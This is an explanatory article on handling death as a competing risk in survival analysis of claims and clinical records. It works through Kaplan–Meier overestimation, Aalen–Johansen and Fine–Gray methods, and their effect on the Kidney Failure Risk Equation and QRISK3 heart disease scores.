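# Death as a competing risk when AI systems mine health outcome data

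## Censoring, competing events and loss to follow-up in health records

In medical statistics, a competing event is one that prevents the outcome of interest from occurring. Death is the most common example. A man who dies of a stroke at 78 will never develop kidney failure, return to hospital or collect another prescription. Studies of old or very ill people contain many such deaths, and an analyst who treats them as ordinary loss to follow-up will overstate the risk of other outcomes.

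The problem goes back to the eighteenth century, when Bernoulli studied how eradicating smallpox would change death rates. To do that, he had to ask what would have happened to the people smallpox killed. Statisticians have had good tools for such questions since the 1970s, but their use is still not routine. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, write that developers of risk prediction models still largely ignore competing events. These models now range from short scores that a doctor can work out at the bedside to neural networks trained on whole disease histories. Language model agents, which plan an analysis, write code and run it on data, can now build them too. Most of this work uses two kinds of record.

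### What claims and clinical records contain

Insurance claims are requests for payment. When a patient sees a doctor, has an operation or fills a prescription, the provider sends the insurer a date and codes for the diagnosis, procedure or drug. Electronic health records are the working files of a hospital or group of clinics, and they hold laboratory results, blood pressures and free text as well as diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in *Real-World Data* (2024), its guidance to drug companies, that neither was designed for research. Codes on a claim are entered for billing and may describe the disease poorly. A clinical record depends on the habits of the staff who keep it, and it covers only care provided by its own system.

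Both kinds of record gain entries only when the patient has contact with care. A healthy patient's record can go years without a new entry, just like the record of someone who has moved away or died.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many people with newly diagnosed diabetes develop heart failure within five years. If the data end in December 2025, a patient diagnosed in January 2023 has at most three years of follow-up. Statisticians call this kind of cut-off administrative censoring. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, think it generally safe to assume that the cut-off date is unrelated to the course of anyone's disease.

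Loss to follow-up occurs when a patient disappears from the data before the planned end of observation, for reasons that may be unknown. People change insurers when they change jobs, move to another city, or stop attending appointments. Claims databases usually hold enrolment dates that show when a patient left, but entries in a clinical record tend to stop without any note of the departure.

The patient may also die before any heart failure appears.

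Lastly, the patient may develop heart failure but be treated at a different hospital. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (2023) cites earlier work in which a single US record system captured less than 30% of a patient's healthcare information. Gaps that large make it hard to distinguish patients without the disease from patients whose diagnosis was recorded only at another hospital. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (2026) compared the records of one large academic health system with Medicare claims for the same older adults with type 2 diabetes. The system's records contained about a third of the encounters in the Medicare data, just over half of the long-term blood sugar tests and nearly 70% of the deaths.

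Unlike the other three problems, care elsewhere leaves the patient in follow-up with the wrong label, which no formula for censoring can correct. Linking the records to another source helps, as does restricting the analysis to patients who receive most of their care in one place. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* (2026) checked 42 clinical variables against linked claims and found fewer errors in patients with more complete records, with a usable threshold at about 30% completeness. A drawback of such a filter is that people who stay with one provider may differ from people who do not.

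### Why death is not ordinary censoring

Censoring means that follow-up ends before anyone has observed the outcome, though it could still occur later. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) explain in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* that the outcome would eventually have been observed if the study had run longer or the patient had stayed in it. Standard methods also assume that, at any given moment, people still under observation have the same future risk as those who have dropped out, at least among patients who are similar on the recorded variables.

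Censoring is informative if it is still related to a patient's risk after the analyst has adjusted for measured variables, and it can bias the estimated risk in either direction. The estimate is too high when healthy participants stop attending because they see no point in further visits, since those who remain are sicker. It is too low when the sickest patients leave to spend their last months with their families. Analysts cannot tell from the remaining data which has happened, but some HIV clinics have found out by tracing the patients they had lost.

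Death does not fit the definition of censoring, because a patient who has died of cancer will not develop heart failure however long the study runs. An analyst who censors patients at death therefore assigns them the same future risk as similar patients who are still alive, when their true risk is zero. Austin and colleagues stress that the resulting risk estimate is too high even if the deaths are independent of the disease.

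### Hazard, survival and cumulative incidence

Let $T$ be the time of a patient's first event, whatever its type. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among people who have so far had none:

$$h(t)=\lim_{\delta\downarrow 0}\,\frac{1}{\delta}\,P(T<t+\delta \mid T\ge t)$$

Here $\delta$ is a length of time that shrinks towards zero. There are two types of event, disease (type 1) and death without the disease (type 2). Each has a cause-specific hazard, $h_1(t)$ or $h_2(t)$, which is the rate of that type among people who have had no event of either type. The two hazards add up to $h(t)$. A disease hazard of 0.05 per year means that in any month about 0.4% of the people still alive and free of the disease will get it.

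The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability of having had no event by time $t$:

$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t \left[h_1(u)+h_2(u)\right]du\right)$$

"Survival" here means being free of both disease and death. The cumulative incidence of the disease is the probability that it happens by time $t$, in a world where people also die:

$$F_1(t)=\int_0^t S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du$$

At each moment $u$, the disease rate applies only to $S(u)$, the fraction of the original group still alive and disease-free, and the integral adds up the new cases. Deaths lower $S$, leaving fewer people who can fall ill. By time $t$, everyone has either developed the disease, died without it or had neither event, so $F_1(t)+F_2(t)+S(t)=1$.

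If the analyst censors deaths, the calculation becomes $1-\exp\left(-\int_0^t h_1(u)\,du\right)$. This is the integral for $F_1(t)$ with $S(u)$ replaced by a larger quantity, the share of people who would still be event-free at $u$ if disease were the only possible event. The result is never smaller than $F_1(t)$, and it is larger once some deaths have occurred before some cases of disease.

### Ten patients by hand

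Suppose a study follows ten patients for six years. One dies in year 1, one gets the disease in year 2, two die in years 3 and 4, and one gets the disease in year 5. The other five reach the end of year 6 alive and without the disease. No one is lost to follow-up, so we can find the six-year risk of the disease by counting. Two of the ten patients got it, or 20%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard estimate of the proportion still free of an event, and it is valid when censoring is uninformative. At each event time the analyst divides the number of events by the number of people at risk, subtracts the result from one, and multiplies all these factors together. With the deaths censored, only years 2 and 5 count. In year 2 nine people are at risk, since one has died, and the factor is 8/9. In year 5 six are at risk, and the factor is 5/6. The estimated risk is

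$$1-\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{5}{6}=0.26$$

or 26%. To see where the extra six points come from, picture each patient as carrying a tenth of the total. When the first patient dies, the method shares his tenth among the nine who remain, so each now carries 11.1%. The case in year 2 uses up 11.1%. After the deaths in years 3 and 4, the same sharing leaves each of the six remaining patients with 14.8%, and the case in year 5 uses up that much. Together they make 25.9%.

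The Aalen–Johansen estimator of cumulative incidence removes people from the group at risk when they die, but does not redistribute their share of the probability to those who remain. At each event time, the analyst multiplies the proportion of people who were alive and disease-free just beforehand by the fraction of those at risk who then get the disease. The estimate is the sum of these products.

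| Year | Event | At risk | Event-free just before | Fraction who get the disease | Added to cumulative incidence | Kaplan–Meier risk, deaths censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Disease | 9 | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 3 | Death | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% |
| 4 | Death | 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% |
| 5 | Disease | 6 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.1 | 25.9% |

In year 2 the product is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and in year 5 it is 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. These add up to 0.2, or 20%. Putter and colleagues note that when nobody is censored, the estimate always equals the number of cases divided by the number of people who started.

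If the three patients who died had moved abroad instead, 26% would have been the right estimate. They could still have fallen ill, and the patients who stayed would have been the best available basis for estimating how many did. The two datasets would have the same dates and numbers at risk, and would differ only in why the three patients left. Without a record of that reason, the analyst cannot choose the right formula.

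### The same error with constant rates

Suppose the disease hazard is 0.05 a year and the death hazard 0.15 a year, both constant, and follow-up lasts five years. Censoring the deaths gives a disease risk of $1-e^{-0.05\times5}$, or 22.1%. With constant hazards the integral for cumulative incidence has a simple solution:

$$F_1(5)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.20\times5}\right)=0.25\times0.632=0.158$$

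15.8% of the group will get the disease. One event in four is a case of disease, so the cumulative incidence can never exceed 25%. After 30 years it is 24.9%, while censoring deaths gives an estimate of 77.7%.

The five-year cumulative incidence depends as much on the death hazard as on the disease hazard. Doubling the death hazard to 0.30 lowers the incidence to 11.8%, even though the disease hazard is unchanged. Similarly, Sierra and colleagues point out that a cancer treatment that did nothing against the cancer but caused fatal heart disease would lower the proportion of patients who die of cancer. The censoring approach gives 22.1% at both death hazards, which would be correct only for someone with no risk of dying. Jeanselme (2025), in *Competing Risks*, showed that the overestimate is largest for the people most likely to have the competing event.

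The mistake is clear when the results are added up, because they total more than 100%. Censoring the cases of disease in the same way gives a five-year risk of death of 52.8%, and 36.8% of people are still event-free. Together with the risk of disease, these figures sum to 111.7%. For the ten patients, the sum is 25.9% + 32.5% + 50%, or 108.4%. The Aalen–Johansen estimates for the same ten are 20%, 30% and 50%, which sum to 100%.

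Espuny-Pujol (2026) proved in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* that if at least two types of event have occurred by the end of follow-up, the Kaplan–Meier estimates of each event's probability and the probability of having no event add up to more than 100%. The excess is the sum of the overestimates for each event. With two types of event, anyone can calculate it from three ordinary survival curves, one for each type and one for whichever event comes first.

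Putter and colleagues found the same problem in data on 329 men with HIV in Amsterdam, for whom the two competing first events were AIDS and the appearance of a more dangerous form of the virus. After 13 years the naive risks were 0.567 and 0.496, which add up to more than one even without counting the men who had neither event. The cumulative incidences were 0.408 and 0.375.

The heart failure example of Austin and colleagues is cleaner still, because they could follow all 16,237 patients for five years through Ontario's death registry. Of these patients, 5,970 (36.8%) died of cardiovascular causes, and the cumulative incidence was also 36.8%. Kaplan–Meier with deaths from other causes censored gave 43.0%. The 6.2-point gap therefore came entirely from treating patients known to have died of other causes as if they had been lost to follow-up.

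The size of the error depends partly on what share of people have the competing event. Austin and colleagues advise giving competing risks serious attention once that share passes 10%. The error also depends on the order of events. Espuny-Pujol gives the example of 100 patients, of whom 30 relapse, 40 die without relapse and 30 have neither event. If all the deaths come first, only 60 people are at risk when the relapses begin, and the naive relapse risk is 30/60, or 50%. If all the relapses come first, the naive risk is 30%, which is correct.

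He draws the same lesson from two real cohorts in which competing events made up 40.2% and 38.9% of all events, yet the overestimates were 7.7 and 0.4 percentage points. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the percentages are shares of events, not of patients. In the second cohort, almost 90% of the 170 liver patients had no event at all and only about seven had the competing event, compared with nearly a quarter of patients in the first. That difference in how often the competing event occurred explains much of the gap between the overestimates.

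His other datasets suggest that the naive estimate can be too high even when fewer than 10% of patients have a competing event. In a separate cohort of 418 patients with the same liver disease, about 6% had a transplant, the competing event, and the naive risk of death was still three percentage points too high (55.8% against 52.7%). The largest error was in 241 people with a blood abnormality that can turn into cancer. Over 25 years, 60% of them died without progressing, and the naive risk of progression was 38.6% instead of the correct 24.1%.

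### What the 22.1% would mean

The 22.1% is the risk of disease in a population where nobody dies first and the disease hazard is still 0.05. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) call this the "risk under elimination of competing events" in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. The 15.8% is the risk without elimination. In their account, whether a death counts as censoring depends on which of the two risks the investigator is trying to estimate.

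Reading the 22.1% as the risk without death requires three assumptions. First, people who died would, had they lived, have had the same later disease risk as survivors with the same recorded history. Second, every group that the records distinguish must include some survivors to stand in for the dead. Third, "without death" must refer to a specific way of preventing deaths, because the method can affect disease rates. A drug that prevented every fatal heart attack might leave the rate of kidney disease unchanged, while a population that gave up smoking would have fewer heart attacks and different rates of many other diseases. Young and colleagues regard this last requirement as particularly troublesome, because an analyst who censors deaths never says how they would be prevented.

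No amount of data can test the assumption that disease and death are independent. Putter and colleagues, following work by Cox and Tsiatis, explain that for any pattern in which the two are linked, there is another in which they are independent and which produces exactly the same observations. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (2024) calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". In the constant-hazard example, 47.4% of people die within five years without the disease. If none of them would otherwise have fallen ill in that time, the five-year risk in a world without death would be 15.8%. If all of them would have, it would be 63.2%. The data are compatible with any value in between, and assuming independence gives 22.1%.

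*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* (2023) prefers methods that allow for competing events when these are common, but still considers naive Kaplan–Meier curves justified in reports on drug safety. It interprets them as showing the risk of an event "as if nothing else could happen before". That is reasonable when the question is whether a drug causes a particular kind of harm and the report states that assumption. It does not help an 80-year-old patient who asks how likely she is to need dialysis, or a hospital that has to plan for the number of patients who will, because some patients will die before they need it.

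### When death is the outcome

Death can also be the event of interest instead of the competing event. Lucke, Hazard and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned*, studied death in hospital using a national Israeli registry of 2,675 people who spent at least a day in hospital with COVID-19 between 1 March and 2 May 2020. Discharge was the competing event, because a patient who goes home alive can no longer die in hospital. By the end of the period, 198 patients had died, 311 were still in hospital and the rest had gone home.

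Lucke and colleagues used a multi-state model, which extends the Aalen–Johansen approach to patients who pass through several conditions. Patients in the model could move between a moderate or severe state and a critical one until they died or went home. The estimated 30-day risk of death was 0.37 when the researchers censored patients at discharge and 0.24 when they counted discharge as a competing event. Discharged patients are no longer at risk of dying in hospital, but censoring them assumes that they have the same risk as those who remain. They are also healthier, so the censoring would be informative even if they were still at risk.

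Both figures are for one age group among patients who arrived in a moderate or severe state. That group was almost certainly the over-80s, since the 30-day risk for patients aged 60 to 79 in that state was only 5.9%. Across the whole registry, the 198 deaths come to about 7%. Among patients who arrived in a critical state, the two methods gave similar curves because fewer of them went home.

The same data show that dropping patients whose outcome is still open can inflate the estimated risk of death. Two early studies from Wuhan had dropped such patients, and one of them excluded 613 of 813. When Lucke and colleagues removed the 311 Israeli patients still in hospital, the estimated risk of death for critically ill patients between 60 and 80 rose from 0.34 to 0.63, because patients with a long illness ahead of them were no longer in the denominator.

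In 2005, *Evaluating mortality in intensive care units* had already recommended treating discharge alive as a competing risk. Yet Lucke and colleagues cite a review of observational studies of COVID-19 drugs in which only one study in 11 had dealt with discharge, by continuing to follow the patients after they went home.

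## Kidney failure predictions in patients who may die first

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the chance that someone with chronic kidney disease will start dialysis or receive a kidney transplant within two or five years. It uses age, sex, the amount of protein leaking into the urine, and the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. An eGFR below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease, and 15 to 29 is stage 4. Most patients in stage 4 are 70 or older, and they are three to ten times more likely to die than to develop kidney failure, according to *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* (Al-Wahsh, Tangri and colleagues, 2021).

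The equation comes from Tangri, Stevens and colleagues (2011), in *A Predictive Model for Progression of Chronic Kidney Disease to Kidney Failure*. They used two groups of Canadian patients referred to kidney specialists between 2001 and 2008. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary of the same title (2011), they built the equation with data from 3,449 patients, of whom 386 reached kidney failure, and tested it on 4,942, of whom 1,177 did.

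Tangri and colleagues fitted the equation by Cox regression, the standard method for relating patient characteristics to a hazard. A Cox model turns those characteristics into a risk as follows:

$$\text{risk}(t)=1-S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_4x_4)}$$

The $x$ values are the patient's four measurements, relative to a reference patient, and the $\beta$ values are their weights. $S_0(t)$ is the estimated proportion of reference patients still free of kidney failure at time $t$. Because the developers censored patients at death, the formula repeats for each patient the calculation that gave 22.1% instead of 15.8% in the constant-rate example. The developers tried a model that allowed for competing risks, but did not publish it because its predictions seemed similar.

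Doctors use the equation to decide who needs a specialist and when to prepare for dialysis. Al-Wahsh and colleagues list risk thresholds of 5% over five years for referral from general practice, 10% over two years for care by a multidisciplinary kidney team, and 40% over two years for dialysis preparation. QxMD's online calculator labels its output simply as the "2 and 5 year probability of treated kidney failure". Some health systems may soon calculate the risk automatically. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* tested how the equation would work if electronic records calculated it at every relevant laboratory test.

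### Testing the equation on Swedish patients

An external validation compares a model's predictions with the outcomes of patients whose data were not used to build it. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, did this with the Swedish Renal Registry, which covers 98% of the country's kidney clinics. They included 13,489 adults who entered the registry between January 2012 and June 2018 with an eGFR between 8 and 30. No patients were lost to follow-up, so the only censoring was administrative, on 30 June 2018.

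Within five years, 2,764 patients reached kidney failure and 3,357 died without it. Ramspek and colleagues calculated the observed risk twice, once with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, censoring deaths, and once with the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which counts deaths as competing events. They repeated the analysis for the 8,654 patients aged 70 or over.

| Five-year results | All patients | Aged 70 or over |
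|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 41% | 34% |
| Observed risk, deaths censored | 41% | 28% |
| Observed risk, deaths counted | 31% | 19% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, deaths censored | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, deaths counted | 0.76 | 0.57 |

In the older group, 1,064 patients (12%) reached kidney failure and 2,847 (33%) died first. The 19% in the table is higher because it allows for the many patients who joined the registry less than five years before the cut-off, some of whom would go on to need dialysis.

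The gap was widest among the patients with the highest predictions. In the top tenth of the older group, the equation predicted that 89% would reach kidney failure within five years. The estimate with deaths censored was 81%, but only 52% actually did. In the top tenth of the whole cohort, the average prediction was 81% and the actual risk was 58%.

Ramspek and colleagues write that the competing risk of death completely explains the overestimate. This fits the whole cohort, where censoring the deaths brings the ratio to exactly 1.00. But predicted risk was 15 points too high for the older patients, and censoring deaths accounts for only nine of those points. The other six must have a different cause. Al-Wahsh and colleagues mention that some older patients choose treatment without dialysis, which may be the cause because the equation counts kidney failure only when dialysis or a transplant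 follows.

A rough calculation from the averages puts both the predicted and actual risks for patients under 70 slightly above 50%, so nearly all the overestimate was in the older group. *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* found a similar pattern among 1,701 patients at a clinic in Ottawa. For patients aged 80 or over, the five-year prediction was 24.7 percentage points too high.

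Over two years the equation did much better. Its average prediction for the whole Swedish cohort was 17%, against an actual risk of 16%, and for the older patients 13% against 10%. This limits the practical harm, since the usual threshold for preparing for dialysis is based on two-year risk. But a doctor who relied on the five-year prediction could send patients for blood vessel surgery, and the hospital visits that go with it, when they were unlikely to live long enough to need dialysis. Ramspek and colleagues advise against using the five-year equation in advanced kidney disease and recommend a four-year model by Grams and colleagues that accounts for death.

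### Why the usual validation misses the error

With deaths censored, the five-year equation appears perfectly calibrated, because its predicted risk and the Kaplan–Meier estimate are both 41%. Both figures estimate the risk of kidney failure if no patient died first, so a doctor can learn little from their agreement about how many patients will need dialysis. Validating the equation on more patients would narrow the confidence interval around the ratio of the two figures, 1.00, but would not expose this problem.

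This happens easily because researchers tend to validate a model under the assumptions they used to build it, as *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease* notes. That study compared the equation's predictions first with Kaplan–Meier estimates and then, on the advice of Ramspek and colleagues, with Aalen–Johansen estimates.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

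Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the proportion of patients who have the event. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the Aalen–Johansen estimate at the chosen time divided by the average predicted risk. For the older Swedish patients, this is 0.19/0.34, or about 0.57 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

An average can hide errors that cancel out, so the analyst should also compare predicted and observed risks across the range of predictions. One way is to sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and calculate an Aalen–Johansen estimate for each. Another is to draw a smooth curve, but this requires an outcome for every patient, including those whose follow-up ended early. Pseudo-values fill that gap. For patient $i$ among $n$ patients, the pseudo-value is

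$$\theta_i=n\hat F_1(t)-(n-1)\hat F_1^{(-i)}(t)$$

where $\hat F_1(t)$ is the Aalen–Johansen estimate for everyone and $\hat F_1^{(-i)}(t)$ is the estimate without patient $i$. Take the ten patients from the previous section, two of whom got the disease. The estimate for all ten is 0.2. Leaving out one of the two cases lowers it to 1/9, so that patient's pseudo-value is $10\times0.2-9\times\frac{1}{9}=1$. Leaving out one of the three who died raises it to 2/9, which gives a pseudo-value of 0.

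If the analyst uses Kaplan–Meier and censors deaths, the man who died in year 1 gets a pseudo-value of 0.26, so he counts as about a quarter of a case even though he never had the disease.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by Harrell's C-index, the proportion of usable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose an 82-year-old with a predicted risk of 60% dies in year 1, and a 60-year-old with a predicted risk of 40% starts dialysis in year 3. If the analyst censors the death, the C-index leaves out this pair, because the older patient might have started dialysis first. But she can no longer start dialysis, so the model ranked the pair wrongly.

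The remedy is to keep patients in the comparison after they die and treat them as never having the event. When the only censoring is administrative, the analyst can extend their follow-up to the date it would have ended had they lived. This lowered the C-index from 0.829 to 0.814 for all the Swedish patients and from 0.817 to 0.791 for the older ones. If patients drop out for reasons related to their risk, the analyst also needs inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives more weight to observed patients who resemble those who dropped out.

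These changes are much smaller than the changes in calibration. The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. Readers of a paper that reports only this index can therefore miss a large overestimate.

### The Fine–Gray model

In 1999 the statisticians Jason Fine and Robert Gray published a regression model that links patient characteristics directly to cumulative incidence. It uses a quantity called the subdistribution hazard. Compare it with the cause-specific hazard from the previous section:

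$$h_1(t)=\frac{dF_1(t)/dt}{S(t)}\qquad\qquad \lambda_1(t)=\frac{dF_1(t)/dt}{1-F_1(t)}$$

The cause-specific hazard $h_1$ is the rate of new cases of kidney failure divided by the share of people who are alive without kidney failure. The subdistribution hazard $\lambda_1$ divides the same rate by the share who have not had kidney failure, including those who died without it.

The dead therefore stay in the group at risk. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, admit that this has puzzled people since the model appeared. The ten patients show why it works. In year 2 one man has died, but he remains in the group, so one of ten people gets the disease. In year 5 the group contains the six patients still under observation and the three who have died, and one of nine gets the disease. Multiplying as in the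 Kaplan–Meier method gives

$$1-\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{8}{9}=0.20$$

which is the correct risk. The dead can never have the event, and keeping them in the denominator stops their share of the probability from passing to the living. Putter and colleagues call the proportion of this group that is still event-free the reduction factor. In year 5 it is 6/9, and multiplying the cause-specific rate of 1/6 by it gives the subdistribution rate of 1/9. In real data a dead patient cannot stay in the group forever, so the analyst removes or down-weights him as administrative censoring would have ended his follow-up.

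The Fine–Gray model assumes that each characteristic multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a constant factor. The resulting formula has the same form as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation:

$$F_1(t\mid x)=1-\left(1-F_{10}(t)\right)^{\exp(\beta x)}$$

Here $F_{10}(t)$ is the cumulative incidence for a reference patient. A positive coefficient $\beta$ means a higher risk and a negative one means a lower risk, but the coefficient's size is harder to interpret. If $\exp(\beta)$ is 1.5 and the reference risk is 20%, the patient's risk is 28%, not the 30% that multiplying the two would give. If the reference risk is 60%, the patient's risk is 75%, not 90%.

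A Fine–Gray coefficient also reflects a characteristic's effect on death. In the example with constant rates, doubling the death hazard lowered the risk of disease without changing the disease hazard. Over five years, the ratio of the subdistribution hazards is about 0.73, while the ratio of the cause-specific hazards is 1. Someone who read 0.73 as a biological effect would wrongly conclude that whatever raised the death hazard protected patients from the disease. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials (2026)* found that the hazard ratios from Cox and Fine–Gray models in simulated heart trials moved further apart as the competing event became more common.

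### Risks that add up to more than one

A Fine–Gray model for kidney failure does not estimate the risk of death. An analyst who wants both risks might fit a second Fine–Gray model with death as the event, but the two models' predictions can be incompatible. In *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021) fitted separate models for cardiovascular and other deaths to data from 9,479 heart attack patients. For 4.9% of the patients, the two predicted five-year risks added up to more than 100%. These patients were 85 years old on average, compared with 67 for the rest.

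The two predicted risks can total more than 100% because neither model limits its prediction to the probability that the other leaves over. Suppose the reference patient has a 45% risk of each event and a one-standard-deviation rise in some measurement multiplies both subdistribution hazards by 1.65. A patient one standard deviation above the reference then has a predicted risk of 63% for each event, or 125% in total before rounding. Austin and colleagues proved that if a characteristic that can take any value affects both events, some value of it will always push the total above 100%, even when it raises one risk and lowers the other. That value may be too extreme to occur in practice, but in this example 38% of a normally distributed population would have a total above 100%.

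The alternative is to fit one Cox model for kidney failure and another for death, then combine the two hazards with the formula for $F_1(t)$ from the previous section. Like the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, the kidney failure model censors deaths. This is harmless at that stage because a cause-specific hazard concerns only people who are still alive. The error comes from turning that hazard into a risk without using the death hazard.

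Risks combined in this way cannot exceed 100%. Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models*, prefer this method when both events matter, and suggest it should perhaps be the first choice even when only one does. It can also reproduce cumulative incidence curves that cross, which a standard Fine–Gray model cannot. The Fine–Gray model is more convenient, because anyone can calculate a patient's risk from published coefficients and a single baseline figure for each time of interest, without a model for death.

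The models often give similar predictions for a single event. Bonneville and colleagues cite three comparisons in which they did, and suggest that each model's flexible baseline partly compensates for wrong assumptions about the effects of patient characteristics. Austin and colleagues consider even an imperfect Fine–Gray model better than a Cox model that ignores death.

Al-Wahsh and colleagues compared all three approaches in stage 4 kidney disease. They built the models on data from 14,619 patients in Alberta and tested them on 2,295 in Manitoba. Tangri, who led the work on the original equation, was a co-author. The models had similar calibration for predictions up to two years ahead. At four years, standard Cox regression predicted a 40% risk of kidney failure for people whose observed risk was below 30%. At five years, it predicted 50% for people aged 65 or over, whose observed risk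 was also below 30%.

Each model also sorted the Manitoba patients into low, intermediate and high risk. At five years, the Fine–Gray model correctly classified 389 people (16.9%) whom standard Cox regression had misclassified, and it misclassified no one whom Cox regression had classified correctly. At two years, it corrected 115 classifications but made 98 new errors, a net gain of only 17. Combining cause-specific hazards corrected 135 classifications at two years and made no new errors.

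Neither method guarantees accurate predictions. In *Predicting the risk of acute kidney injury in primary care*, Koshiaris, Archer and colleagues (2023) built a Fine–Gray model on data from 1.77 million English patients to predict hospital admission or death from a sudden loss of kidney function. They recalibrated it with pseudo-values and tested it on another 3.8 million people. The observed-to-expected ratio at ten years was 0.63, close to the ratio for the older Swedish patients, even though this model accounted for competing deaths.

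### When the correction is small

Takkavatakarn, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models to predict end-stage kidney disease in chronic kidney disease*, left the competing risk of death out of their models and argued that it made little difference. They used four methods, including a neural network and a simple regression, to predict which of 3,160 patients with stage 4 disease would reach end-stage kidney disease within three years. The data were hospital records from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. All four methods discriminated about equally well, scoring 0.76 or 0.77 on a scale like the C-index. Within the three years, 538 patients reached end-stage disease (17%, though the paper reports 21%) and 291 (9.2%) died first. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was similar to the estimate that treated death as a competing risk, which the researchers attribute to low mortality.

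The argument is sound if all the deaths were recorded, but 9.2% is surprisingly low. At the rates that Al-Wahsh and colleagues report for Alberta, about 28% of patients would die before kidney failure within three years. The Alberta patients were older (74 on average, compared with 69), but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Takkavatakarn and colleagues don't mention linking their data to a death registry, so some patients who died outside the hospitals may have been counted as survivors.

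The models also differ from the Kidney Failure Risk Equation in how they treat death. They predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the 2,622 patients in the "no" group include the 291 who died. When predicting how many patients will reach kidney failure, "no" is the right label for someone who died first, but not necessarily for someone who moved to another hospital after a year and may have started dialysis there. The bigger risk with these models is therefore that they underestimate how many patients will reach kidney failure.

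*Planning of kidney replacement therapy in advanced CKD using the KFRE formula* provides better evidence for a small correction, because deaths were known and the horizon was short. It followed 503 Spanish patients with an eGFR below 20. Of these, 248 started dialysis or received a transplant, and 94 died first. When death was treated as a competing event, the two-year equation slightly underestimated the risk of kidney failure. In *Recalibrating the kidney failure risk equation for a Mediterranean European population*, by contrast, the equation overestimated the risk among 165,371 primary care patients with an average age of 78, and a Fine–Gray version performed best.

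### When to ask about the risk without death

Ramspek and colleagues think the risk "assuming no occurrence of death" usually has little clinical relevance, though they allow for exceptions. One might be a patient with failing kidneys and a dangerous heart valve problem who wants to know how likely she is to need dialysis if she has the valve replaced. Her current risk of kidney failure partly depends on the chance that she will die of the heart problem first.

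She could still die of something else after the operation, so even she does not need the risk in a world without deaths. Her doctor can use a pair of cause-specific models to estimate her risk with the death hazard lowered to a realistic level, provided that the operation leaves the kidney failure hazard unchanged. With the constant rates used earlier, surgery that cut her death hazard from 0.15 to 0.05 per year would raise her five-year risk of kidney failure from 15.8% to 19.7%.

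## Heart disease risk scores and the patients they overestimate most

Far more people get a heart disease risk score than a Kidney Failure Risk Equation score, and most of them feel well. A general practitioner enters the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status and medical history, and gets the probability of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. If the probability reaches a threshold, the doctor offers a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

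The threshold in England is 10%, according to *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025), a quality standard from NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service. It was 20% until 2014. Thresholds have fallen in many countries as statins have become cheaper and the evidence for them has grown.

Suppose statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. If 40 people with a ten-year risk of 10% take them for ten years, one person avoids an event. If the score is too high and the true risk is 7%, 57 people have to take them for one to avoid an event. The other 56 take a daily pill for a decade, with some risk of side effects and no benefit.

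### QRISK3 in older and sicker patients

English doctors use the QRISK3 score. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted separate Cox models for men and women to the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84. Like the developers of the kidney equation, they did not account for patients who die of something else first.

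A team at the University of Dundee and elsewhere tested the score in 2021 on 1.48 million women and 1.42 million men from UK general practices. None had cardiovascular disease or took statins at the start, and the researchers linked their records to hospital data and death registrations. Over a median follow-up of five years, about 0.5% of patients aged 25 to 44 died of causes other than cardiovascular disease, compared with about 20% of those aged 75 to 84.

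When the researchers censored these deaths, QRISK3 was well calibrated in the whole population and in younger people, but it overestimated risk for older people. When they counted the deaths as competing events, it overestimated risk overall, and most of all for older people and those with several other illnesses. Censoring deaths therefore explains only part of the overestimate at older ages, as with the Swedish kidney patients aged 70 or over.

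The same team then built CRISK, a version of the score that accounts for death. In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) fitted Fine–Gray models to two-thirds of the patients, using the same risk factors as QRISK3, and tested them on the rest. A second version, CRISK-CCI, adds the Charlson index, a count of serious illnesses weighted by how deadly they are. The index helps because patients with the same blood pressure and cholesterol can have very different chances of living long enough to have a heart attack.

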